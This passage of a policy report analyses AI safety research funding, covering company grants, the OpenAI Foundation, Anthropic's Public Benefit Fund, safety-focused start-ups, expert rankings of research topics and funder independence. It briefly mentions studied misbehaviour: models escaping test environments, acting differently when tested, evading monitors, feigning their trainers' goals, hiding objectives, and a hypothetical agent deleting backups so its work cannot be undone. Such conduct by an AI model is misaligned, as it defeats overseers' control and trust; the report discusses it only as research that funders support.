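Companies' support for outside researchers is easier to see, because they announce it. The leading developers' main joint effort was the AI Safety Fund, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. The companies provided only part of the fund's announced total of over $10 million, since Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* also lists philanthropic backers, including Jaan Tallinn and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. OpenAI's nonprofit gave $1 million in 2024 to a safety fund at the Meridian Institute, which ran the AI Safety Fund at the time, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026).

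By comparison, in 2025 OpenAI alone spent $10 million on research and development roughly every five hours.

The fund also became less independent of the companies. In June 2025 the Meridian Institute announced that it was closing, and the Forum took over the fund's management. The most recent grantees date from December 2025. Manifund found no new ones in 2026 and thinks the fund is winding down, since the Forum says the remaining money will go to narrow projects on "urgent bottlenecks". The four companies have not announced a similar replacement, though all are much richer than when they started the fund.

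Other companies have also offered funding, each on terms that reflect its business. Mercor, which supplies experts to help train AI models, announced a $5 million safety fund in September 2026. Awards can pay for researchers' hours, use of commercial models, conference expenses and the time of experts from Mercor's own platform. Applicants must be in the United States or the UK, and the money goes to their institution, which can be a university, nonprofit, public benefit corporation or small start-up. Start-ups that sell AI training data, and so might compete with Mercor, are not eligible. The fund supports mainstream alignment research on topics such as models that escape from closed test environments or behave differently when they can tell they are being tested.

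Thinking Machines Lab, the company of OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, funds safety research with credits rather than cash. Its *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) describes awards of up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, its service for fine-tuning AI models (training them further for a particular purpose). The research must concern open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and alter. The company had recently released two such models.

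One of its suggested experiments is to fine-tune a model on defensive computer security skills, such as detecting attacks, and then measure how much it improves at both defence and attack. If defence improves more, developers might be able to release models that help defenders without helping attackers nearly as much. Another is to find safeguards that survive when someone fine-tunes a model to remove them. This research is useful, and few people could do it without a service like Tinker, but it would also make the company's own models safer to release. The list is only a set of suggestions, but a researcher who wants to study something unconnected with training models has little use for the credits.

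Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, made the largest of these offers. On 13 October 2026 it committed computing "valued at $250 million" over five years to research in the UK on making AI agents safe and secure. That is $50 million a year, more than half of UK AISI's planned budget of £60 million (about $80 million). As with other computing credits, the cost to Nvidia may be much lower than the stated value.

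The hypothetical six-person group from the start of the report spends $400,000 of its $2 million budget on computing. A full Tinker grant would cover an eighth of that $400,000, if the service suited the group's experiments. Even if Nvidia supplied all its computing for free, the group would still need $1.6 million in cash for salaries, rent and everything else. Credits are therefore most useful to groups that already have a funder, and their main effect may be on which experiments those groups choose to run.

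Joint calls can reduce a company's influence. In 2026 Google DeepMind ran a call for research on the safety of many interacting AI systems, in partnership with Schmidt Sciences, ARIA, the Cooperative AI Foundation and Google's charitable arm. The partners offered up to $10 million in total, in awards of up to $1 million over one or two years. OpenAI went further with its grant to the Alignment Project, saying that the money did not influence UK AISI's selection of projects. The project's rules allow funders to score applications by their own criteria, so if OpenAI's statement is accurate, the company has given up that power.

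Some company giving has little to do with safety research. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Corps pays fellows and gives at least 400 host organisations $10,000 each and free Claude credits. The hosts are nonprofits that don't work on alignment. The programme may well help them, and it will also introduce them to Anthropic's product.

### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. After it created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, the nonprofit's annual expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). In 2024 the nonprofit gave away $7.6 million. At least a quarter of this went to safety, including the $1 million for the fund at the Meridian Institute and $950,000 to the University of California, Berkeley, for Superalignment research.

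In October 2025, OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, and its nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) relays a New York Times report on the foundation's latest tax filing, which lists assets of about $167 billion at the end of 2025. These were $140.2 billion in equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares. The foundation had about $14 million at the start of that year.

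At the time of the reorganisation, the foundation pledged $25 billion to curing diseases and "AI resilience", but gave no time frame. In March 2026 it said it would invest at least $1 billion over the next year across four areas. By early December, according to press reports relayed by TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*, it had paid out hundreds of millions and approved $1 billion in grants over eight months, which met the target early by the foundation's own method of counting.

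These sums are large for a new grantmaker but small relative to the foundation's assets. The $1 billion is about 0.6% of what it held at the end of 2025. The OpenAI Foundation isn't legally a private foundation, so it isn't bound by the rule that American private foundations generally have to pay out about 5% of their investment assets each year. For the OpenAI Foundation, that would be more than $8 billion. It also can't easily spend shares in an unlisted company, and selling many of them quickly could lower their price.

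Most of the giving announced so far is for other causes.

| Programme | Amount | What the foundation had made public |
|---|---|---|
| Life sciences, first grants | $100 million | Grants announced in April 2026, starting with Alzheimer's disease |
| Public Data for Health | Over $125 million | Examples of funded projects, in September 2026 |
| Jobs and the economy | $250 million | A budget for grants, partnerships and its own projects |
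| People-First AI Fund, 2026 | $50 million | A full list of 163 recipients, in October 2026 |
| AI resilience | Over $130 million | No list of recipients by 1 November 2026 |

*Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) describes one of the health grants, which will create open datasets for predicting how the body absorbs drugs. The Insider's *Фонд OpenAI выделит $250 млн на исследования об адаптации работников* reports that the money for jobs will go partly to the foundation's own programmes, possibly including work to model how economies will change.

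The OpenAI Foundation's People-First AI Fund gave $40.5 million to 208 community nonprofits in its first round in 2025, nearly all of the roughly $41 million the foundation awarded that year. The second round averages about $307,000 per recipient. *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026) lists a legal aid office that is testing AI tools for handling new clients, a jazz workshop that wants to make its concert archive searchable, and local newsrooms. The grants are unrestricted, and recipients can use any company's AI tools or none, so the grants are less useful as marketing than free credits for one product. The fund is meant to help communities use AI and have a say in how it is used, and it does not pay for research on whether AI systems are safe.

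Safety research falls under AI resilience, which Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI cofounder, leads. He wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* (June 2026) that the programme would announce its first grants soon. He also acknowledges that OpenAI's early staff thought a good outcome depended mainly on solving the technical alignment problem, which he now considers only part of the task.

The foundation has not said how it will divide the $130 million between AI model safety and the programme's other three areas, which are biological defence, computer security and young people. An equal split would give model safety about $33 million. Taylor says in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that this area will include independent testing, stronger industry standards and basic research on avoiding or detecting safety problems. These are sensible things to fund, but outsiders can't judge the programme until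 they know who is getting the grants. The team is small and contracts take time, which may explain the delay, though the foundation named all 163 recipients of its community grants on the day it announced those grants.

The OpenAI Foundation was also still building the team that is supposed to choose its safety grants. Its job advertisement *Program Officer, AI Model Safety* was still open on 1 November and describes the post as that of a "founding grantmaker". The person will investigate projects, recommend grants to the board, help find founders for new organisations, and work with a separate team that supplies grantees with what the foundation calls "AI resources". Researchers have no way to apply for funding, so they depend on the staff finding them.

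The board's role is a problem because Bret Taylor chairs both the foundation's board and the company's. If a grantmaker recommends paying a group to show that an OpenAI model is unsafe, the recommendation goes to a board whose chairman has duties to the company that sells the model. The grant could also reduce the value of the foundation's shares in the company.

OpenAI has some safeguards. The OpenAI Foundation controls the company, and a committee of the foundation's board oversees safety and security at both. The foundation has added Paul Christiano to its board and to this committee. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He also advises CAISI, the US government's AI testing body, where he will stay out of OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. He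 is only a non-voting observer on the company's board.

Controlling the company gives the foundation a much stronger way to support safety than making grants does. If the foundation got OpenAI to move 1% of its research and development budget into safety, that would be worth $192 million a year at 2025 levels, more than the first $130 million for AI resilience. The foundation could also delay a dangerous product. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University who studies nonprofits, told WTOP News that whether OpenAI's product serves humanity is as important as whether the money it creates goes to charity.

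### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

On 18 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it would commit 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund. Sultan and Shah reported in *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund* that the plan needed stockholders' approval. Anthropic has since listed on the stock market, and cash.ch's *ChatGPT-Gründer OpenAI will Umsatzsprung auf über 100 Milliarden Dollar* reported that it was worth about $1.5 trillion at the start of December. At that price, 5% would be worth about $75 billion, roughly 40 times what the funders in Manifund's table expected to give to AI safety in 2026. The share price had swung sharply since the listing, so the fund could be worth much more or much less.

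The fund may also grow. For every 50% rise in Anthropic's value above a baseline, the board can, but does not have to, add another 2% of the shares. Anthropic did not disclose the baseline when it announced the plan. If it were $1 trillion, the board could first add shares at a value of $1.5 trillion, which would bring the stake to 7%, or $105 billion.

Anthropic's examples of what the fund might do include large donations to established nonprofits, direct payments to particular groups of people, and action on AI's effects on workers, for which the company has already committed $200 million. The New Indian Express' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* quotes the company as saying that "bolder approaches may be needed" given the pace of AI progress. Alignment research isn't among the examples, but the announcement doesn't exclude it. The fund can't use its shares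 for lobbying or political donations, but it should still be able to pay for academic research on AI law. On X, Elon Musk, who runs a rival company, recommended giving the shares directly to the public.

Anthropic will wholly own its public benefit fund, a limited liability company, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new 'public benefit fund'*. This is almost the reverse of OpenAI's structure, in which the nonprofit controls the company. Neither structure gives a critical researcher much distance from the developer, but the OpenAI Foundation at least has a charitable mission and its own board. How independent Anthropic's fund will be depends on rules that the company has promised to publish later. Researchers may find it easier to get money from Anthropic's cofounders and employees, since the cofounders have pledged 80% of their wealth and the company matches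 some employees' gifts of shares.

### Investors who back safety firms

Some researchers have left the big companies to start firms that describe safety as their purpose. These firms belong to a wider group of new AI laboratories set up around well-known researchers. *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (Singh, 2026) cites a report in The Economist that investors put $23 billion into 29 such laboratories founded over two years. Fewer than 35% of them had released a commercial product. Most of that money is not for safety research, so adding it to the philanthropic totals would make the field look many times richer than it is.

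Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024, a month after he left OpenAI. The company raised $1 billion within four months and later reached a reported valuation of $32 billion. Nvidia then invested another $5 billion, bringing the total raised to $8 billion, more than four times what Manifund's funders expected to give in 2026. The company says it has "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", and that it will develop more capable AI while keeping safety ahead of capabilities.

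Sutskever left a company where his team had to compete with ChatGPT for computing power, and a firm without other products should not have that problem. But its investors still expect a return. Suppose an investor who bought in at a $32 billion valuation thinks the firm has a 10% chance of success and will otherwise be worth nothing. The investor breaks even on average only if success makes the firm worth $320 billion, and profits only if it is worth more. A firm is unlikely to reach that value by publishing safety research that anyone can use for free. It would have to sell a very capable AI system, or persuade a buyer that it was close to having one.

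The firm therefore can't treat safety and capabilities research as separate, however sincere its founder is. If its researchers concluded that nobody could make superintelligence safe, the public would benefit greatly from knowing, but investors could lose almost everything. A nonprofit could publish the same result and survive. Nvidia is a partial exception among the investors, since it can also profit by selling chips to the laboratories it backs.

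Anthropic, which also presents itself as putting safety first, is an encouraging example for these investors. Its 2026 funding round valued it at $965 billion, and by December its market value was about 55% higher, although some of the increase may be new money raised in the listing. Investors did well because customers wanted Claude. The company's safety research may have helped by making the product more reliable, but that gives investors a reason to pay for the kinds of safety that customers notice.

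Conjecture, a smaller firm, has explored a design that limits what an AI system can do and makes it reason in ways people can follow. Some customers, such as hospitals or banks, might pay extra for a system they can check. But investors who expect the most capable systems to make the largest profits have less reason to fund a deliberately limited one.

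## Which research problems get the money?

AI companies and their investors pay most readily for safety research that customers notice. Few philanthropists and governments publish their spending by topic, so it is hard to tell whether they make up for this by funding other work. Coefficient Giving, for example, publishes only a combined total. The remaining evidence comes from experts' rankings, open funding calls, a few very large grants and counts of published papers. It suggests that interpretability has attracted many researchers, that money for testing and controlling dangerous models has grown fast, and that few people study how AI systems behave in everyday use.

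### What experts want studied

*The Singapore Consensus* (2025) is a list of technical research topics that scientists from rival companies and countries could all accept. A committee of eight, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, drafted it from the International AI Safety Report and from the research agendas of governments, academics and AI companies. More than 100 people from 11 countries discussed the draft at a conference in Singapore on 26 April 2025, and the organisers revised it over several rounds of comments. The participants included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, researchers from Chinese universities, and officials from government safety institutes. The result has three parts:

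- **Development** covers specifying what a system should do, building it, and verifying that it meets the specification.
- **Assessment** covers measuring how likely and how severe a harm is, through audits, tests for dangerous abilities and studies of AI's effects on society.
- **Control** covers monitoring a system after it is built and stepping in when necessary. It also includes research on helping society adapt.

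The list leaves out policy research and doesn't rank its topics. When participants keep revising a draft until everyone is content, it tends to include everyone's favourite subject. This process is useful for finding common ground, but it doesn't help a funder choose between audits and interpretability.

In *Expert Survey*, a project of the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) tried to rank the topics. They invited 515 researchers, and 53 responded between December 2024 and March 2025. Respondents picked the subjects they knew from a list of 105 technical areas and rated their agreement with two statements about each from 1 to 5. The first, measuring importance, was that solving the problem would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion of economic damage. The second, measuring tractability, was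 that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. An area's score is its average importance multiplied by its average tractability, so the maximum is 25.

Forecasting which new abilities will appear as models grow scored highest, at 21.25 (5 for importance × 4.25). But only three people rated its importance, and if one of them had given it 4 instead of 5, it would have scored 19.8 and dropped to third. Results with more raters are more reliable. Tools for monitoring AI agents scored 19.7 with nine raters, and methods for finding abilities that a model hides or that nobody has measured scored 18.6 with sixteen. Six of the top ten areas involved testing for dangerous capabilities, and general machine learning theory came near the bottom.

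The respondents had some reason to rate research areas generously. O'Brien and colleagues found many of them by looking up who had written well-known papers in each area, so people were often rating fields in which they might apply for the $10 million themselves. All but one of the 53 respondents named at least one area as both important and tractable. The answers were anonymous, so nobody can check how far people favoured their own work.

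The choice of $10 million also affects the ranking. Respondents thought it very important to control access to models (4.75) and to secure the supply chain behind them (4.57), but doubted that $10 million would achieve much (2.75 and 3.00). A problem can therefore score low because it needs far more money, even if it is important. Resolution's $160 million grant is 16 times the sum in the question, so the survey is little help in judging whether spending that much on alignment theory is wise.

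Earlier surveys mostly asked about safety as a whole. In 2016, 47% of machine learning researchers surveyed wanted it to be a higher priority, according to *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

### What the 2025 call invited

*A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) is the most detailed public account of the research that the largest funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), wanted to support. The funder offered about $40 million over five months for 21 research areas, typically in grants of $50,000 to $5 million.

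| Group | Areas | Marked as favourites | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial machine learning | 5 | 4 | Testing whether AI systems could get past whatever is monitoring them |
| Sophisticated misbehaviour | 5 | 2 | Models that pretend to share their trainers' goals |
| Model transparency | 7 | 1 | Using a model's internal workings to steer it |
| Trust from first principles | 2 | 1 | Estimating the probability of very rare failures |
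| Alternative approaches | 2 | 0 | New ideas for aligning superintelligence |

Transparency, which is mostly interpretability, had the most research areas, but Open Philanthropy favoured only one of them, using interpretability for practical tasks. It explained that interpretability had so far outperformed other methods in few cases. It also warned that its list was "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with". An equal split would have given each area on the list about $1.9 million, a fifth of the amount in the IAPS survey's question.

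In a longer guide to its call, Open Philanthropy (2025) shows how it tried to avoid paying for work that companies would do anyway. For the call's first research area, it wanted studies of cases in which a model competently pursues a goal its developers had tried to forbid, not cases in which the model makes a mistake. If an AI agent deletes a company's backups because it misread the file names, a more capable model will probably get them right. But if the agent was trying to stop anyone from undoing its work, a more capable model might do that more effectively.

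This is a sensible way to spend scarce philanthropic money if ordinary mistakes do fade as models improve, but someone else must then pay for research on mistakes that harm people in the meantime. The guide also gave priority to accidental triggers over deliberate attacks, putting safety ahead of security. None of the 21 areas covered model theft, and Open Philanthropy ran separate calls for proposals on governance and on capability tests.

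The call was also a poor guide to later funding. Open Philanthropy set an especially high bar for three areas, including new approaches to aligning superintelligence. Yet the next year's grant to Resolution was partly for new theory about alignment.

### Sorting the grants

Individually recorded grants and government programmes up to mid-2026 total about $764 million. Field-building accounts for $326 million, evaluations for $97 million, and interpretability for only about $1 million. Of the total, $84 million fits no single safety topic.

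These figures are only a rough guide, because each grant has one label, chosen from a public description, and some of the largest entries are whole budgets. The field-building figure includes the £100 million that the UK government set aside for the taskforce that became UK AISI. About two-thirds of the evaluation money went to government bodies in Canada, Australia and the European Union, which also do other work.

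The interpretability figure is the least believable. It leaves out general support for groups that study interpretability among other things, all research inside AI companies, and the $50 million invested in Goodfire, an interpretability start-up. If even a tenth of the 2025 call's $40 million went to its seven transparency areas, that alone would be four times the recorded total.

The trend in governance funding also depends on which years are compared. Grants labelled as governance rose from about $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023. But a comparison that starts in 2019 could show a fall, because in that year Open Philanthropy gave $55 million over five years to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group at Georgetown University.

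By 2026 a few large grants mattered more than any open call. Coefficient Giving's staff recommended over $70 million for Redwood Research. Together with the grants to Resolution and Epoch AI, that is about seven times the amount of the 2025 call, although the money covers several years. All three organisations work on several problems and can change direction. Epoch's forecasting fits the area that ranked first in the IAPS survey, but Epoch also builds benchmarks and is adding research on the economics of AI, so any division of its $68 million by topic would be a guess.

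### What the papers are about

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorts 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Each paper is placed in the single category that fits it best. The report's publisher, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, first announced 61 papers, then found that faulty code had left some out.

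| Topic | IAPS expert survey | Share of company papers | Open Philanthropy's 2025 call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from human feedback | One method rated important (4.00) but hard (3.22) | 39% | One area, on models that trick their raters |
| Interpretability | Testing and applying its methods ranked 13th | 24% | Seven transparency areas, one a favourite |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | Six of the top ten areas | 11% | One area, plus a separate call |
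| Control of untrusted models | Ranked 15th | 0% | One area, a favourite |
| Safety of interacting AI systems | Every area in the top 30 | 0% | No area of its own |

Companies published most on the subject with the clearest commercial use. Experts valued multi-agent safety, which studies how AI systems interact, but the companies had published nothing specifically about it.

Companies don't publish everything, so Delaney and colleagues also asked whether each kind of research would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful. They concluded that three subjects might progress slowly without outside money: multi-agent safety, systems that are safe by design, and "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study them.

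Two years later, the forecast looks partly right. Anthropic has published prominent experiments on deceptive models, including one in which it trained a model to hide its objective. The other two subjects now have outside funding, through ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme and the multi-agent call that Google DeepMind ran with several partners. Google DeepMind's part in that call suggests that companies will pay for some research they are slow to do themselves.

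*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI, dated January 2020 to March 2025, by authors at five companies and six American universities. A language model classed 1,178 of them as safety and reliability research. The companies published mainly on alignment and pre-release testing, while research on ethics and bias came mostly from universities.

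Strauss and colleagues then searched all the papers for words about risky uses, such as medicine and finance, and about problems such as misinformation, persuasion and false statements. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers matched. After adjusting for shared authorship, they counted 9 company papers and 53 university papers on medical settings, and 8 company papers and 53 university papers on misinformation.

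The percentages are shares of all generative AI research, and safety and reliability made up only 16% of the companies' papers. The search terms were also narrow. The medical terms included "hospital" and "clinician", so the search could have missed a paper that mentioned only patients and diagnoses. On the other hand, many of the matching papers weren't about safety, and in finance only 18% were.

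The gap is still too large for a few missing keywords to explain. But grants alone might not close it, because companies hold the records of how people use their products. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, the Omidyar Network and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation funded the study. None of them is among the 13 funders in Manifund's table, so a count of grants from only those 13 would have missed this research.

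Newer figures show that the field has grown beyond what its usual funders support. The three main machine learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) accepted 9 AI safety papers in 2019, or 0.3% of the total. In 2026 they had accepted 999, or 8.3%, before NeurIPS took place. Interpretability is the largest category, with 657 of the 2,328 safety papers accepted since 2019, compared with 55 on tests for dangerous capabilities, 26 on governance and 9 on control. A language model sorted the papers by title and abstract, so the classification of borderline papers is uncertain. The counts for testing and control are also low partly because much of that work appears in reports and blog posts.

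Of the 954 safety papers from 2026 with full text available, only 150 had a visible link to a well-known safety organisation or funder. In 2019, 5 out of 9 did. Some authors will have left a funder out of their acknowledgements, but universities and other employers probably paid for much of the rest. Philanthropic totals therefore cover a shrinking share of the safety research at these conferences.

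### Does money lead or follow?

AI control is an example of funding that came before the research agenda. Open Philanthropy gave Redwood Research about $20 million in 2021 and 2022, and Redwood set out its agenda on control in 2023. None of the 80 company papers, which run to July 2024, is about control. By 2025, according to O'Brien and colleagues, Google DeepMind and staff at UK AISI had endorsed the approach. Open Philanthropy backed a promising group before anyone could have written a call for proposals on control, so this is a better argument for general support than for funders' ability to pick topics.

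Researchers started working on evaluations before most funders supported them. The group that became METR began testing models for dangerous abilities in 2022, and Apollo Research followed in 2023. Nearly all the recorded grants for evaluations date from 2024 and 2025, after ChatGPT made AI a political subject and governments began setting up testing institutes.

As reinforcement learning from human feedback became a standard way to train commercial chatbots, the number of papers on it and closely related methods rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, by a keyword count. The research no longer needed philanthropic funding to continue.

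Drawing a general rule from cases like these would be risky. Funders record a grant when they award it, but the resulting paper may appear two years later. Keyword searches also miss early work on a topic that doesn't yet have a settled name. So a gap of a year or two between money and papers could come entirely from how people count them.

### How much safety research mainly improves products?

The large share of company papers on human feedback supports a common objection, that much "safety" research is product development under another name. Ren and colleagues tested part of this objection in *Safetywashing*, the study described at the start of the report. They compared models' rankings on safety and capability using Spearman's rank correlation:

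correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n³ − n)

Here n is the number of models. Suppose there are five, and the safety test swaps the first with the second and the fourth with the fifth. Four models have each moved one place, so the correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 80%. Identical orders give 100%, and exactly reversed orders give −100%. Ren and colleagues treated anything under 40% as low.

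The two alignment tests, MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, were well above that. Results for other kinds of safety varied widely.

| What the test measures | Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Answering hard science questions, used in research on supervising advanced AI | GPQA | 77.7% |
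| Avoiding discrimination in decisions such as loans | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Behaving ethically in text adventure games | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% |
| Not simply repeating the answer a user prefers | Sycophancy | −66.8% |

A model can apparently know more about ethics without behaving any better. On the last two tests, more capable models tended to do worse, so a company could not have improved its score just by training a bigger model. But a low correlation with capability doesn't prove that a test is good, since random scores would have one too.

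Defenders of alignment research usually distinguish capability, which is what a system can do, from alignment, which is whether people can direct it towards the goals they choose. Ren and colleagues reply that the standard alignment tests don't capture this difference. They also argue that people prefer intelligent assistants, so training a model to satisfy people's preferences partly means making it more intelligent.

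But a correlation across many models can't show what a particular technique does to one model. Ren and colleagues' own results on calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, illustrate the problem. The Brier score, a common measure, averages the squared gap between the probability a model gives and what turns out to be true, so lower is better. A model that is 50% confident and right half the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is 99% confident and right 99% of the time. On yes-or-no questions, though, the first scores 0.25 and the second about 0.01, because the second is more accurate. Across language models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone had 20.1%. Ren and colleagues accept that the Brier score can still be useful for comparing calibration techniques on a single model.

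Research on supervising advanced AI deserves the same allowance. An experiment might use GPQA's questions to test whether a non-expert can identify the right answer after watching two AI systems argue about it. A model's own GPQA score measures how much science it knows, not whether the argument helped the non-expert. The high correlation is a good reason to distrust a company that presents its GPQA score as progress on safety, but it gives little reason to reject the experiment.

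The 39% share of company papers on human feedback therefore doesn't measure product work. That category includes research on AI debate, which Delaney and colleagues considered too undeveloped to help current products, and it leaves out papers in other categories that did improve products.

A funder who wants to avoid subsidising companies could start with problems that got worse as models became more capable, such as sycophancy. Companies have mixed incentives to fix sycophancy, because many users like a chatbot that agrees with them. In more than 5,000 papers, adjusted for shared authorship, Strauss and colleagues found only 22 on sycophancy, persuasion and related behaviour, and just 6 of those came from companies.

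## Can the research be independent of those who pay for it?

A funder can influence research without asking for a particular result. Researchers may avoid criticizing a donor they depend on, or drop a topic that no donor likes. Funders may also choose people who already agree with them, so the field can lean toward the funders' views even if every grantee is sincere.

Critics of AI safety funding often conflate three worries: that the field depends on one dominant funder (Coefficient Giving), that its donors' wealth is tied to AI companies' shares, and that the companies themselves pay for research. Fixing one can make another worse. For example, recruiting Anthropic's employees as donors would make the field less dependent on Coefficient Giving but more dependent on Anthropic's share price.

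### One dominant funder

Coefficient supplied 72% of the 2025 money in Manifund's table, most of it from Good Ventures. Good Ventures has no staff of its own, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, so Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz rely on Coefficient, which they co-founded, to find and assess grants. A group that loses their support can't easily replace it.

Some of the alternative funders also rely on Moskovitz's money. He now pays for almost half of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round, and the launch plan for Lightcone Commons had him giving about $5 million to its first round, Manifund reports. Applicants to these funds face different judges, so a project that Coefficient's staff dislike still has a chance, but one that Moskovitz himself dislikes has fewer funders to turn to.

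The clearest evidence of an avoided topic is from late 2024, when Luke Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog in an online discussion, confirmed that Good Ventures did not think it was the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. He called the boundary fuzzy and said the exclusion was much narrower than critics had claimed. Open Philanthropy recommended such projects to other donors instead. Muehlhauser said that millions of dollars, maybe tens of millions, were available for them, but that in years of searching his team had found only a few good enough to recommend.

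That shortage is hard to interpret. Conservative policy experts may have had little interest in catastrophic risks from AI. But people who think the largest funder is closed to them also have less reason to start an organisation, so a funder can discourage proposals and then truthfully report that it receives few. One participant argued that a funder this important should be open about what it won't support, because someone who expects a refusal might do more good by earning money and donating it.

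Another participant guessed that an applicant who publicly criticised Moskovitz or Good Ventures could be denied a grant, while accepting that Open Philanthropy was happy to work with its own critics. Muehlhauser later posted examples of staff and grantees criticising leading AI companies. Two of the people on his list were journalists at a publication that Open Philanthropy had never funded, but the rest is decent evidence that grantees can criticise the companies. The list doesn't test the participant's guess about criticising the donor, and outsiders can't easily test it either, because people who keep quiet leave no record and funders seldom explain their rejections.

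There is at least one small counterexample. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* traces the personal links between Anthropic and Coefficient and discloses in the same paragraph that Coefficient is the outlet's main funder.

### Donors who own AI shares

Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*. He was also a non-voting observer on Anthropic's board, according to a New York Times article that Jacobine (2026) quotes in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*. In early 2025 he and Tuna moved the shares into a non-profit vehicle, partly to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest".

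Forbes estimated in November 2025 that the stake was worth $500 million. It later put the stake at up to 0.8% of the company, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted*. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share and closed that day at about $97, for a market value of $1.3 trillion, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026). Other reports give a value of $1.5 trillion, perhaps because they count the shares differently. At $1.3 trillion, a 0.8% stake would be worth about $10 billion.

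Giving the shares to a foundation removed the personal gain, but the foundation still has an interest in their price. If Anthropic does well, the foundation can give away more, and its grantees can do more of the work they believe in. People who care mainly about their cause may find that prospect more tempting than money for themselves.

Jaan Tallinn, another early investor in Anthropic, has described his policy as, roughly, investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. One objection is that an investment looks like an endorsement and makes it socially harder to criticise the company later. But his funding priorities, as listed by Manifund, include speed limits for AI, liability laws and off-switches, any of which could reduce Anthropic's profits, so his giving doesn't look like an attempt to protect his shares.

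Personal ties may matter as much as shares. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and now works at the company. Transformer reported that nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in February 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence laboratory combined. When these employees look for advice on giving, many will probably ask people they already know.

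Anthropic's founders and employees may soon have a lot to give. The seven founders have pledged 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price, according to WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The pledges are not legally binding, and they cover every cause the founders care about, not just AI safety. The founders sold more than 23 million shares in the listing, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), which at $83 each comes to about $1.9 billion. Many of Anthropic's 5,300 employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, and nobody knows what those shares will be worth then.

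### The $40 billion projection

Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, was restating a model by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe when he mentioned "$40-ish billion dollars a year" in new giving (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). Ransohoff estimated that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in philanthropic assets. If donors spent 10% of that each year, they would give away $37 billion.

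Only Anthropic had gone public by late November 2026. The 10% payout rate is also doubtful. In *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy*, the consultancy Geneva Global expects AI donors to behave much like earlier rich donors and pay out closer to the minimum. At 5%, roughly the legal minimum for American private foundations, the total would be $18.5 billion. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy quoted by WFTV, thinks the sense of danger around AI could make these donors give faster than their predecessors, although few technology executives have so far given away most of their fortunes.

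Most of this money would go to other causes, but a tenth of $18.5 billion would match the total philanthropic funding for AI safety in 2026, which is about $1.85 billion. Berger told Smith that Coefficient had "basically no idea" how much of the new wealth it would handle. He also denied that Coefficient was the "Anthropic Foundation", though Smith describes it as a favourite of Anthropic's executives.

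### If AI shares fell by 80%

Suppose a research group spends $10 million a year. It gets $6 million from a foundation that gives away a fixed percentage of its assets and holds half of them in AI shares. Employees of an AI company give another $2 million by donating shares, and a government and a donor with no AI wealth give $1 million each. AI shares then lose 80% of their value, and everything else stays the same.

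| Source | Before | After | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
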